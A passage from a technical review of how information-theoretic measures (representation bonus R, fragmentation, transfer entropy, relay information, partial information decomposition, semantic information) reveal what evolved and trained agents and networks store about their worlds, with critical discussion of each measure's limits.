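score = 1.1^(correct − incorrect) × (1 + R/Rₘₐₓ)

Here Rₘₐₓ is the highest possible value of R. The bonus can at most double the score, which is worth between three and four additional correct decisions, so an agent can't reach a high score through R alone. A mutation that makes an agent store more about the world often brings no immediate advantage and usually disappears. The bonus is meant to preserve such a mutation until a later one lets the agent use the information.

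Selection for R produced a greater number of perfect agents than selection for performance alone, but Kirkpatrick notes that rewarding other measures of a network also gave better agents in fewer generations. Schossau and colleagues discuss several such measures, including predictive information and how densely a network's nodes connect. The improvement by itself is therefore not strong evidence that R captures what the agents were missing. Almost any reasonable second objective may help a population escape a dead end.

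Kirkpatrick, whose doctoral advisers were Hintze and Adami, later tested selection for R much more widely. He used a world 16 cells wide, with 64 starting conditions, and ran evolution for 40,000 generations. Over 800 runs, Markov brains evolved with the bonus performed better on average than those evolved without it, and the chance of a difference that large arising by accident was about 2 in 10⁶⁷. Because this probability also depends on the number of runs, it shows that the effect is real but not how large it is. He found the same advantage in all eight combinations of block sizes and blind-spot widths that he tried.

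Kirkpatrick also checked whether selecting for R had hidden drawbacks. He tested agents on a pair of block sizes that they had not evolved with. In three of eight such tests, the agents selected for R did slightly better, and in the other five there was no significant difference. Random sensor errors hurt both groups equally if they began only after evolution. When the errors were also present during evolution, selection for R produced better agents. Kirkpatrick suggests that noise makes the number of correct decisions a less reliable guide for selection, and that R provides a second one. Selection for R also allowed him to score each agent on far fewer starting conditions with little loss of performance.

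Kirkpatrick's results with other architectures show that increasing R does not always make an agent better at its task. In one architecture, which he calls GP-Forest, a separate tree of mathematical operations computes each hidden and output node. Rewarding R in these controllers raised their R but had almost no effect on how well they caught blocks. The same reward significantly improved performance in a weaker architecture that held little information about the world without it. Kirkpatrick concludes that the method helps only systems that otherwise have trouble forming representations.

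A higher R may not be desirable beyond a certain point. Kirkpatrick used MAP-Elites, a search method that sorts agents into bins by chosen characteristics and keeps the best performer in each bin. The characteristics he chose were R and how widely an agent's information was spread over its nodes. For block-catching, the best average performance came from agents with an R between 0.8 and 1.0 bits, well below the maximum of 3. A successful agent doesn't need to hold everything about the block at all times, because some of it is in view and some of it no longer matters once the agent has decided where to go.

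To find out why the bonus works, Kirkpatrick compared the wiring of brains evolved with and without it. Loops, which a brain needs for memory, made up about 8% of the connections in both groups. The groups differed in how mutations along the ancestral line changed R and performance, and he attributes most of the benefit to this change in the course of evolution. That fits the idea that mutations can survive until they become useful, but the same explanation could apply to many other bonuses.

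Kirkpatrick describes a control that would separate these possibilities, in which the blocks come in two colours irrelevant to the task and agents are rewarded for information about colour. He thinks this would probably not speed up adaptation, and writes that such cases "can and should be tested". If the colour bonus worked as well as the bonus for size, position and drift, the gains would come from having a second objective of any kind. If it did not, the gains would depend on the experimenter having picked world variables that the agent needs.

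## Where in the network the information sits and how it moves

R is a single number for the whole controller, so it does not show which nodes hold the information. Experimenters need to know which nodes do if they want to intervene on the network, as does anyone trying to predict what would fail if part of it broke.

### Concepts smeared over nodes

*The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) compares three kinds of evolved controller on the block-catching task: Markov brains, recurrent neural networks and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). The recurrent networks feed ten of their outputs back in as inputs at the next step. The LSTMs have a second stream of recurrent states and more complex rules for updating it. Of the 400 runs for each kind, 154 Markov brains, 130 recurrent networks and 64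 LSTMs ended with a perfect score.

For these perfect controllers, Hintze and colleagues computed R separately for every hidden node i and every concept c. The concepts were the three world bits that can add to R (size, drift and position):

r(c,i) = I(E_c;M_i|S)

A brain designed by hand would probably have one node per concept and zeros elsewhere. To measure how far an evolved brain departs from this, they compare the concepts in pairs within each node, take the smaller value of each pair and add up the results:

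Σᵢ Σ_{c<d} min[r(c,i), r(d,i)]

A node with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about position contributes 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 bits. A second sum compares nodes in pairs within each concept, and so measures how widely each concept spreads across the network:

Σ_c Σ_{i<j} min[r(c,i), r(c,j)]

Markov brains were the least smeared on both measures and recurrent networks the most, with LSTMs in between. Wiring may explain this, since a gate in a Markov brain connects a handful of nodes, whereas nearly everything connects to everything else in the other two.

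Hintze and colleagues also replaced sensor readings with random bits at increasing rates. Markov brains were the most robust and recurrent networks the least. The researchers take this as a sign that smearing makes a network vulnerable to noise. The evidence for this link is thin because their trend line runs through just three points, one average for each kind of controller, and the controllers also differ in their wiring and in whether their nodes are binary or continuous.

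The smearing scores also miss any bit that two nodes hold only in combination, because each node alone has an r of zero. But they count redundant copies. If all ten nodes hold the same full bit about size, each of the 45 pairs adds 1 bit to the second sum, although nine of the nodes could fail without any loss of information.

### Information that no single node holds

In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) detect jointly held information by looking for the smallest set of nodes whose joint state carries a required share of a variable's entropy, for example all of it. The size of this set is the variable's fragmentation.

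The first task is a pure memory test. The agent receives one random bit per step, and its five outputs have to reproduce the bits from one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. In 100 of 250 runs, evolution produced a Markov brain that did this perfectly with its eight memory nodes. In some of these brains, each output could be predicted from a single memory node. In another, the output with the longest delay had a fragmentation of 2, because its value depended on two nodes, m2 and m7, and neither carried any information about it alone.

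To see how this works, call one incoming bit x and the next one y. The brain combines them so that m7 holds x XOR y, while m2 holds y:

| x | y | m2 = y | m7 = x XOR y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so each node alone carries 0 bits about x, while the two together carry 1 bit. The same was true of the coin-toss cells that together recorded a block's size. At the next step the brain computes m7 XOR m2 = (x XOR y) XOR y = x and outputs the original bit.

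Bohm and colleagues call this encryption because it is the same operation as a one-time pad, with x as the message and y as the key. The whole cycle is just a cumbersome way of delaying a bit, and the secrecy has no function in the brain. Encryption was still not rare among their evolved brains, and one output in another brain had a fragmentation of 3.

Finding such sets means checking combinations of nodes. Ten nodes have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets, which a computer can check quickly. Twenty nodes have 1,048,575, and each further node doubles the number. Bohm and colleagues start with the smallest sets and stop at the first that suffices, which saves a lot of work when information is concentrated but little when it is highly fragmented. Larger sets also need more data. Ten binary nodes have 1,024 joint states, so the 1,600 moments in the block-catching test of Marstaller and colleagues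 would give fewer than two observations per state on average if every state occurred.

Bohm and colleagues use the same search to trace information through time. For each node, they find the sets of nodes at the previous step that perfectly predict its state, and draw an arrow from each member to that node. Sometimes two sets predict a node equally well, and the recordings alone cannot show which is the cause. Checking the network's wiring resolves only some of these cases.

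They applied this to a harder block-catching task, in which agents had to catch blocks two cells wide and also those three cells wide that drifted right. The diagrams for the last quarter of each fall were simpler than those for the whole fall. In the simplest brain, the sensors no longer contributed anything by then. One memory node drove the motors, and the memory reliably held only which way to move. Someone who looked for the block's size at that stage would not find it, although the agent's decision had depended on it.

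Random mutations did more damage to perfect brains with many arrows than to perfect brains with few. This was true among Markov brains and among recurrent networks, so it is better evidence than the smearing study that complicated storage is fragile. However, it concerns mutations, not noisy sensors.

### Transfer entropy

Bohm and colleagues could record every node at once. Neuroscientists usually can't, and many of them instead compare recordings in pairs using transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. It measures how much the past of one variable, X, improves the prediction of another, Y, beyond what Y's own past already provides:

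T(X→Y) = I(Yₜ₊₁; X past | Y past) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Y past) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Y past, X past)

Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction. If X is a series of fair coin tosses and Y copies each toss one step later, T(X→Y) is 1 bit and T(Y→X) is 0. The experimenter chooses how many past steps to include in the calculation.

In *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, Lungarella and Sporns (2006) studied how a robot's body and movements shape the information in its sensors. One of their robots had a camera in its head, which turned to follow a red ball on the end of the robot's arm. The arm jumped to a new position every ten steps. In a second condition, the head replayed recorded movements, so it moved the same way but not in response to the camera image.

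When the head responded to the image, the centre of the image had lower entropy and higher mutual information than in the replay, because the head kept bringing the ball back there. The robot's movements had created regularities in its own sensor data. Transfer entropy from image to head movement was also clearly positive, and it almost disappeared in the replay. Some transfer entropy from head movement to image remained in the replay, since the replayed movements still shifted the image.

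Transfer entropy depended heavily on the robot's surroundings. From image to head, it peaked at 0.29 bits when the ball jumped every 5 steps but at only 0.05 bits when it jumped every 100 steps, and it was not significant when the ball stayed still. The connection from camera to head was the same throughout, so a value can be low simply because the connection had little to transmit.

Learning and body shape also affected the values. In one run with a four-legged robot, red blocks were rewarding at first, and transfer entropy from the red sensors to the head peaked at 0.449 bits. After the reward switched to blue blocks, transfer entropy fell for the red sensors and rose for the blue ones, peaking at 0.412 bits. In a simulated robot on wheels, packing the light receptors more densely at the centre of the retina increased transfer entropy in both directions, although the robot behaved in much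 the same way. Lungarella and Sporns caution that hidden common causes can make any measure based on recordings alone misleading, and that a full causal account will need interventions.

### Two ways for transfer entropy to mislead

Hidden causes are not the only problem. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, show that transfer entropy can mislead even when nothing is hidden. In their first example, X is a series of coin tosses, Y starts at random, and each new value of Y combines the previous two:

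Yₜ₊₁ = Xₜ XOR Yₜ

Neither X's past nor Y's past alone helps to predict Y's next value, but together they predict it perfectly. The one bit of information comes from the combination, so crediting it all to X is no more justified than crediting it all to Y's own past. Yet the transfer entropy T(X→Y) is 1 bit, as if one bit moved from X to Y at every step. James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy overestimates the flow from X.

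In the second example, X and Y are coin tosses and Zₜ₊₁ = Xₜ XOR Yₜ. Both T(X→Z) and T(Y→Z) are zero, although X and Y together completely determine Z.

Both errors come from synergy. Transfer entropy misses information that X provides only in combination with a third variable. Like R, it also lumps together the information that X's past provides by itself and the information it provides only in combination with Y's past.

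James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Modes of Information Flow*, propose a way to separate the two parts of transfer entropy. They calculate I(X past; Yₜ₊₁ | Y past) with different coarsened or noisy versions of Y's past, and take the lowest value as the intrinsic flow from X. The rest of the transfer entropy is synergistic flow. The first example then has 0 bits of intrinsic flow and 1 bit of synergistic flow, as it should. However, the lowest value is only an upper bound on intrinsic flow as they define it. The second example still gives zero if the calculation includes only X and Z, because the method needs Y to detect the joint influence.

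### A test against known circuits

XOR is an extreme case, but transfer entropy also misses some of the information in an AND gate. With random inputs, each of the gate's two inputs has a transfer entropy of 0.31 bits to the output. The output has 0.81 bits of entropy, so 0.19 bits are unaccounted for. How much such errors matter depends on which gates a network contains. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, examined this in Markov brains, whose wiring can be fully inspected.

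Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved 100 populations of brains on each of two tasks. In motion detection, a brain receives two readings from each of two neighbouring sensors and has to tell whether something is moving one way, the other way, or not at all. In sound localization, it has to identify which of five directions a sound comes from by the difference in arrival time at two "ears". They recorded every node of the brains that performed perfectly, in all possible trials, and calculated transfer entropy for every pair of nodes. They counted any value above zero as a connection and compared the results with the actual influences, which they derived from the gates.

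| Average per perfect brain | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Real connections detected | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Share of real connections detected | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| False connections reported | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Share of unconnected pairs reported as connected | 6.4% | 15.0% |

The shares in the last row look small only because most pairs of nodes have no connection. False connections made up 54% of those that transfer entropy indicated in motion detection and 62% in sound localization. Some ran backwards, from effect to cause, which can happen when a periodic signal creates accidental correlations. Raising the threshold above zero removes some false connections but also loses real ones.

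These were close to ideal conditions, with noise-free nodes, complete recordings and a known time lag of one step. Recordings from living tissue have none of these advantages, but researchers still use transfer entropy to look for causal links in them. For example, *Information flow in cultured neuronal networks by transfer entropy* (Minoshima, Segawa and Hosokawa, 2026) applies it to the electrical spikes of cultured rat neurons.

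### Relays in a trained network

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the nodes that pass information from input to output in a network trained by gradient descent. The network classified images of handwritten digits and had a single hidden layer of 20 nodes. Let E be the digit in the image and A the network's answer, and divide the hidden nodes into a candidate set M_R and the remainder M₀. The relay information of the candidate set is

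I(E;A;M_R|M₀) = I(E;A|M₀) − I(E;A|M_R,M₀)

The hidden nodes together determine the answer, so the last term is zero, or nearly zero because the calculation reduces each node to two values. Relay information is therefore the additional information the answer gives about the digit when the states of the remaining nodes are already known. Because it involves the output, it comes closer than I(E;M) to measuring how much information the network uses.

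Hintze and Adami avoid checking every subset by starting with all 20 nodes as candidates and repeatedly moving one into the remainder, choosing the node whose removal loses the least information. This took about 30 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 24 hours for the full search, and fewer than 0.9% of subsets did as well as or better than the ones it chose. The shortcut can fail when information is redundant. If three nodes relay a digit and two others also relay it, removing any one of the five loses no information, so the order of removal determines which group appears to matter.

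The method was checked on a second network built from ten small ones, each with two hidden nodes and trained to recognize one digit. The correct pair of nodes for each digit was therefore known in advance, and the method found it in every case. In the ordinary network, the method found no such modules. Relay information was spread over the hidden layer, and many of the nodes that carried it were individually dispensable.

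They then disabled sets of nodes by fixing their activations at zero. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in the resulting damage in the network built from parts, and at least 45% in the ordinary network. The measure therefore identifies nodes that matter, but in an ordinary trained network it is a rough guide and can't replace disabling the nodes to see the effect.

Hintze and Adami estimate that their shortcut could handle 1,000 nodes in 24 hours. The number of images is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time, because their 60,000 images can produce at most 60,000 patterns of activity. In a layer of 1,000 nodes, the remainder would soon contain enough nodes to give nearly every image a unique pattern. Those nodes would then seem to identify every digit, and the relay information of all the others would be near zero regardless of their actual role.

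The training method may also affect how widely information spreads. *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* reports that evolved recurrent networks transfer information along narrower routes than networks trained by gradient descent. The comparison uses transfer entropy, so it has the same problem with XOR.

### Synergy in language models

Large language models have far too many units to search over subsets, so Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured pairs in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. Their units are mostly attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. While a model generated 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each prompt, they recorded the size of every head's output at each token. They used partial information decomposition, extended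 to time series, to estimate how much information each pair carried redundantly (available from either head alone) and how much synergistically (available only from both together). They averaged these estimates over each head's pairs to rank the heads from most redundant to most synergistic.

In models from several families, the synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers and the redundant ones in the early and late layers. In snapshots of one model during its training, this pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

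Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also switched off heads in order of synergy, which changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads did the least harm. They also trained only half of a small model's heads at a time. Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the largest improvement, but under supervised training, which half they trained made no significant difference.

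These heads may have been important because of their depth in the network rather than their synergy. They sit mostly in the middle layers, while a random selection comes from all layers, so damaging them also damages a particular depth. Comparing them with less synergistic heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations. The analysis also reduces each head's output, a long list of numbers, to its overall size, and it includes no world variable. It can show that two heads jointly predict their own later activity, but not what that activity is about.

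*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) defends using pairs by arguing that a full decomposition over all units is intractable. But pairs can miss information held by a larger group. If a bit is the XOR of three independent random nodes, every pair of them carries 0 bits about it. The paper also treats the noise and switching-off experiments as evidence that the synergistic heads are causally necessary for tasks that require combining information.

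## Comparing sizes across a delay: trained agents, random networks and the source of information

The synergy scores of attention heads do not show what the heads hold information about. In a small simulated agent, an experimenter can choose a variable in the environment and trace information about it from the sensors to the response. A relational categorisation task suits this well because the right response depends on the sizes of two objects that never appear together. One object falls towards the agent and disappears before the second falls. The agent has to catch the second object if it is smaller than the first, and avoid it otherwise.

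The agent should catch a medium-sized second object if the first was large and avoid it if the first was small. To get both cases right, it must be in a different state when the second object appears, depending on which came first. The difference might be in its neurons or in the position of its body, but something must still carry information about the first object's size after that object is gone.

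### One agent analysed twice

Beer and Williams (2015), in *Information processing and dynamics in minimally cognitive agents*, evolved agents for this task. They analysed how one of them works using information theory and, separately, dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. The agent's controller is a network of neurons whose activity changes continuously in response to the sensors and the other neurons.

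For the information-theoretic analysis, they compared runs with objects of different sizes at matching moments. If a neuron's activity halfway through the fall varies with the object's size from run to run, it carries information about size at that moment. Repeating the calculation for every moment gives a curve for each neuron:

I(size of first object; activity of neuron i at time t)

For the block-catching agents, R pooled all the moments of a fall into one number, so it didn't show when information arrived or was lost. In the size-comparison task, the agent watches the first object passively, and the curves show how information about its size builds up in the neurons and which neurons still hold it at the end. While the second object falls, the information about the two sizes combines into information about their relative size, which the agent needs for its decision.

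An agent's neurons may not hold all the information about an object's size. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, a talk on the same work, Beer reports that evolution produced both largely disembodied strategies and strongly embodied ones, which rely partly on the body and its movements. For example, an agent could drift to one side after sensing a large object and so store the size in its position, much as the grid agents did before their memory was reset.

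The dynamical analysis treats the activity of all the neurons at one moment as a point in space, so each run traces a path. Beer and Williams wanted to explain why the paths of runs that end in a catch separate from those that end in avoidance. They used a quasistatic approximation, in which they held the sensory input at its current value at each moment and worked out where the neurons would settle. Such a point is called an attractor. Early in the second fall there is one attractor, and every path heads towards it. Later, the changing input creates two attractors (a bifurcation), and the paths divide between them. The attractors can pull the paths apart even if the neurons never reach either one.

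One neuron carries the most information about relative size during the interval when the paths for catching and avoiding are furthest apart. Its information curve shows when and where the comparison is available, but the bifurcation is needed to explain why two runs with nearly equal sizes end in opposite actions. A single path does not show what the neurons' activity is about, because this depends on how the activity would have differed with another size, and mutual information is likewise undefined for a single run.

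### The dynamical objection

Rodney Brooks's argument against internal models has a broader counterpart in cognitive science. In *What might cognition be if not computation?* (1995), the philosopher Timothy van Gelder took the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, as his main example. The engine spins a spindle with two hinged arms. When it runs faster the arms rise and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine down again. The angle θ of the arms obeys

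d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where ω is the engine's speed, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms, and n and r are constants for the gearing and friction. A second equation describes how the speed depends on the valve. According to van Gelder, the governor has no representations and no steps in which it could turn one representation into another. Arms and engine continuously change each other, and he considers "standing for" too simple a relation to describe this. Cognition, he suggested, may work in the same way.

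Wheeler's *For Whom the Bell Tolls* also defends doubts that an agent's activity in its world can be explained by the manipulation of representations in its head. Some of the evidence came from evolved agents. Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* analyzed the dynamics of an agent that catches circular objects and avoids diamond-shaped ones.

Measuring the information in the arm angle would not refute van Gelder, who can accept that the angle carries information about the engine's speed and still deny that it represents anything. When the arms are raised and hold a steady angle, their angular velocity and acceleration are zero, and the equation reduces to (nω)² cos θ = g/l. Each speed then has its own angle, so over a range of steady speeds the angle carries complete information about the speed.

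Beer and Williams reply that the informational and dynamical descriptions are complementary. In his talk, Beer calls the two theories "distinct mathematical lenses" and asks what sort of explanation each provides, rather than which approach to cognition is right. In the later essay *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he argues that the mathematical concept of a dynamical system is too general to be a theory of anything by itself. This weakens van Gelder's inference, because a controller full of stored symbols also changes over time according to some rule. Describing an agent with differential equations therefore does not show that it lacks representations.

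Smooth dynamics can also be described in discrete steps. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, although the pairing reversed unpredictably. They recorded the state of a three-neuron agent at the end of every smell and every reward or punishment. The states fell into clusters, and the moves between clusters formed a finite-state machine like the controllers in the grid experiment. They caution that the machine summarises how the circuit normally operates but is not equivalent to it.

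The reply convincingly defends using both kinds of analysis, but it does not settle what counts as a representation. The relational agent is a better candidate for having representations than the governor because it has to act on the size of an object that is no longer there, not because of the number of bits involved. This is close to what Haugeland meant by standing in for something absent.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

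Following information through an agent also means separating redundancy and synergy from unique information, which only one part of the system carries. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition, the method behind the synergy scores of attention heads, for this purpose. For a target E and two sources A and B, they write

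I(E;A) = redundant + unique to A

I(E;B) = redundant + unique to B

I(E;A,B) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

In the relational task, for example, suppose that sizes are whole numbers, that the first object takes each value from 3 to 11 equally often, and that the second is one larger or one smaller at random. The target is the answer, "larger" or "smaller", which carries 1 bit. The first size carries 0 bits about the answer. The second carries 2/9, or 0.22 bits, because the extreme values 2, 3, 11 and 12 determine the answer, while the other values leave both answers equally likely. The redundant information cannot exceed what the first size carries, so it is zero, and the 0.22 bits are unique to the second size. The remaining 0.78 bits are synergistic, meaning that they are available only from the two sizes together.

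Usually the parts are harder to find. Mutual information gives the left-hand sides of the three equations, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns, so one of them needs a separate definition. With more sources there are more parts, such as information available either from one source alone or from two others together. Williams and Beer arrange these in a lattice, a diagram that orders them by how inclusive they are. As *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) notes, the lattice gives the decomposition its structure but does not determine the sizes of the parts.

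Williams and Beer chose to define redundancy. They first measure how much a source A reduces surprise about one particular outcome e:

I(e;A) = Σₐ p(a|e) log₂ [ p(e|a) / p(e) ]

For each outcome they take the smaller of the values for the two sources, then average over outcomes:

I_min(E;A,B) = Σₑ p(e) min[ I(e;A), I(e;B) ]

To adapt one of their examples, suppose that a block is small, medium or large with equal probability. Cell A is on only for large blocks and cell B only for small ones. Each cell alone carries 0.918 bits about size, and together they carry log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. For a large block, A removes all 1.585 bits of surprise, while B only rules out "small" and removes log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits. The reverse holds for a small block, and for a medium block each cell removes 0.585 bits. The smaller value is 0.585 bits for every size, so the redundancy is 0.585 bits. Each cell then has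 0.333 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.333 bits are synergistic, since only the two cells together identify a medium block.

### One bit of redundancy between independent cells

For the medium block in this example, cell A rules out "large" and cell B rules out "small". These are different facts, but I_min counts them as shared because the amounts of information are equal.

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, show that I_min can give redundancy between sources that share no information. Let X and Y be independent fair bits, and let the target be the pair (X,Y). X might be a cell that records a block's size and Y a cell that records its direction. The target has four equally likely values with 2 bits of surprise each. Learning either X or Y halves the possibilities, which removes 1 bit of surprise about any of the four. The smaller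 value is therefore 1 bit in every case, so I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy. As a result, the equations give each cell 0 bits of unique information instead of 1, and they give 1 bit of synergy instead of 0.

Harder and colleagues propose that any redundancy measure should have the identity property, meaning that when the target is a copy of two sources, the redundancy must equal the mutual information between them, which is zero here. Their own measure for two sources achieves this by checking whether the sources change the target's probabilities in the same direction, not only by the same amount. It also keeps every part of the decomposition nonnegative.

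This repair does not work for every number of sources. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no decomposition on Williams and Beer's lattice can have the identity property and always avoid negative parts. For example, suppose the sources are two coin tosses and a third bit that records whether they differ, and the target is all three bits together. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target holds 2 bits of information. By the identity property, two single bits share no information about the target, but each single bit shares 1 bit with the pair formed by the other two. These three shared parts do not overlap, so they add up to 3 bits, and some other part of the decomposition must be negative to bring the total down to 2.

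A researcher with more than two sources therefore has to choose between a measure that can count equal amounts of information as the same information and one that can give negative values.

### Networks that cause what they predict

Candadai and Izquierdo (2020), in *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, used the decomposition to ask where a network's information comes from. They measured predictive information, by which they mean the information that a network's present state carries about a future stimulus. (Marstaller and colleagues use the same name for the information that sensors carry about later motor states.)

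They started with two kinds of system in which the source of the information is obvious. They evolved 100 networks that generate a rhythm by themselves, drive the environment with their output and receive nothing from it. They then fed the generators' rhythms to 100 random networks that have no effect on the environment. For every system they recorded 500 trials from different starting conditions and measured how much information the network's state carried about the environmental signal one short time step later. The generators and the passive networks carried similar amounts.

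Mutual information can therefore arise because the agent causes the state of the world, even if it has learned nothing about it. Conditioning on the sensors does not help, because a generator has no sensors and its R equals its full mutual information. By this measure, it would represent a world from which it has never received a signal. Klyubin and colleagues ruled out such influence in the grid experiment by drawing the starting position at random before the controller acted, but an experimenter studying the future stimulus cannot do that.

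Candadai and Izquierdo instead divide the present network's information about the future stimulus according to its source in the previous time step. The sources are the past network and the past environment. Write Red(…) for the information about the future stimulus that the listed items share. The contributions are then

from the network = Red(present network; both pasts together) − Red(present network; past environment)

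from the environment = Red(present network; both pasts together) − Red(present network; past network)

from both redundantly = Red(present network; past network; past environment)

Unlike transfer entropy, these quantities count only information about the chosen stimulus. An idealised system in which everything that carries information holds the same single bit shows how they work:

| Which past states hold the bit | Information in present network | From network | From environment | From both redundantly |
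|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Environment only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The plain mutual information is 1 bit in every row. The source can be identified only while the past of either the network or the environment lacks that bit, so Candadai and Izquierdo calculated the contributions separately at each moment. In the generators, the information came from the network at first, then became redundant soon afterwards when the environment synchronized with the rhythm. The environment never contributed unique information. The passive networks showed the reverse, with the information coming from the environment at first. Averaging over a whole trial would have hidden these patterns because the network and environment are synchronized for most of it.

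Candadai and Izquierdo used I_min for the redundancy because it was the only approach they found that guaranteed non-negative parts with four variables. With the two independent cells, I_min converted unique information into redundant information, so finding that network and environment are fully redundant is weaker evidence than finding that one of them contributes something unique. In these systems, though, the wiring confirms the answer. They also caution that, in general, decomposition does not establish causes. It worked here because starting a trial or changing a stimulus disturbs the system and briefly desynchronizes the network and environment.

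### Trained and random networks on the relational task

They next studied a version of the relational task with no body and no falling objects. A network of three neurons receives a number between 3 and 11 for 5 units of time, then nothing for 10 units, then a second number for 5 units. The second number is one higher or one lower than the first, and the network should output +1 or −1 accordingly. In 100 separate runs, evolution produced 100 networks that could do this. The best one classified every second number correctly, and it scored 93.12% rather than 100% only because its output was not exactly +1 or −1.

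For comparison, Candadai and Izquierdo made random networks by shuffling the parameters of the evolved ones. They shuffled each kind of parameter separately, so input weights, for instance, stayed input weights and kept their range. The random networks could not do the task, but over the whole task they carried about as much predictive information as the evolved networks. While the first number was present, they also carried the same amount of information about the second number as the evolved networks did.

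This information comes from the environment. The first number narrows the second down to two values, so any network whose state varies with its input will also carry information about the second number. Decomposition confirmed that in both groups the information came from the stimulus, with no contribution from the network's own dynamics. This information doesn't determine the answer, because the first number leaves "higher" and "lower" equally likely.

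The random and evolved networks entered the delay with similar amounts of information about the second number, but the random networks tended to lose theirs by the end, while the evolved networks kept it. In the best evolved network, the stimulus was at first the only source of information about the first number. As the network encoded that number, the stimulus and the network provided redundant information, and when the stimulus stopped, the network became the only source. The information became redundant again when the second number arrived, because that number is a clue to the first.

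Random networks are therefore a necessary baseline, and they have to be compared with trained networks at the right moment. On its own, a trained network's total would have suggested that training had taught it to predict, but a shuffled copy's total was just as high. At the end of the delay, the same comparison reveals the memory that the task requires. R would also reveal it if measured then, because the sensors register nothing. Shuffling a trained network's weights is a stricter control than building a random network from scratch, because it changes only how the weights are arranged, not their sizes.

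The amount of information depended on the environment as well as on the network. Candadai and Izquierdo took the same evolved networks and, without further training, let the second number take any of nine values instead of two. The networks still performed the task, but while the first number was present, they carried much less information about the second than before. They encoded the first number just as well, but that number was now less informative about the second. Knowing the first number leaves 1 bit of uncertainty when there are two equally likely successors, and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits when there are nine.

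All these systems are open-loop, meaning that either the network influences the environment or the environment influences the network, but not both. Beer and Williams's agent steers while the second object falls, so its movements and its sensor readings affect each other. Candadai and Izquierdo's method compares information across time points by assuming that one side's distribution stays fixed, an assumption that fails when influence runs both ways. They leave extending the method to freely moving animals for future work.

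## A foraging agent and the information it needs to survive

A total in bits does not measure how much of the information is useful to the agent, as Candadai and Izquierdo's random networks showed. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) proposed testing this by destroying the correlations between an agent and its environment, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the agent still survives. They call correlation of any kind syntactic information, and define semantic information as the part of it that the agent needs to continue existing.

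A bird that has hidden its food and remembers where will probably starve if it wakes up in a different forest. Nothing is wrong with its memory or with the new forest, but the memory no longer matches the bird's surroundings. By contrast, rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble within a year, and a hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean is much the same an hour later.

### Scrambling and viability

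The method needs a starting distribution over agents and environments, an end time τ, and a viability function V, which measures how well the agent has kept itself in existence at τ. Let E be the state of the whole environment at the start and M the agent's internal state. Full scrambling replaces their joint distribution with

p(e,m) → p(e) p(m)

Every environment stays as common as before, and so does every internal state, but one no longer carries information about the other. In a simulation, an experimenter can do this by giving each agent the initial internal state of an agent from another run, chosen at random. Everything then runs on under the same rules until τ. The value of the information is

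ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Full scrambling measures the value of all the information together, but doesn't show which part of it matters. To find that part, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble selectively. They choose a function φ that merges some states of the environment, and draw the internal state from p(m|φ(e)) instead of p(m|e). The agent keeps its information about which merged group the environment belongs to, but loses any distinctions within the group. The scrambling ranges from none, when φ merges no states, to full, when it merges all of them. The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that any φ preserves while leaving viability at its original level.

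Kolchinsky and Wolpert take V to be the negative entropy of the agent's state, including its body, at time τ. Living things occupy a tiny share of the arrangements their matter could take (for the bacterium *E. coli*, they cite an estimate of about one in 2^46,000,000), so an agent whose possible states are widely spread is almost certainly dead. But a system can have low entropy without being alive, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the measure would not detect a rhinoceros turning into a human, or the reverse, because both have low entropy. If the experimenter can specify which states count as alive, the probability of being in one of them is a simpler choice for V.

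### Two bits, one of them useful

Suppose that food lies to the left or right of an agent and the background is red or blue, with all four combinations equally likely. The agent starts with both facts in memory. It has energy for one trip, walks in the remembered direction, and starves at step ten if it has found no food. Viability is the probability that the agent is alive after step ten.

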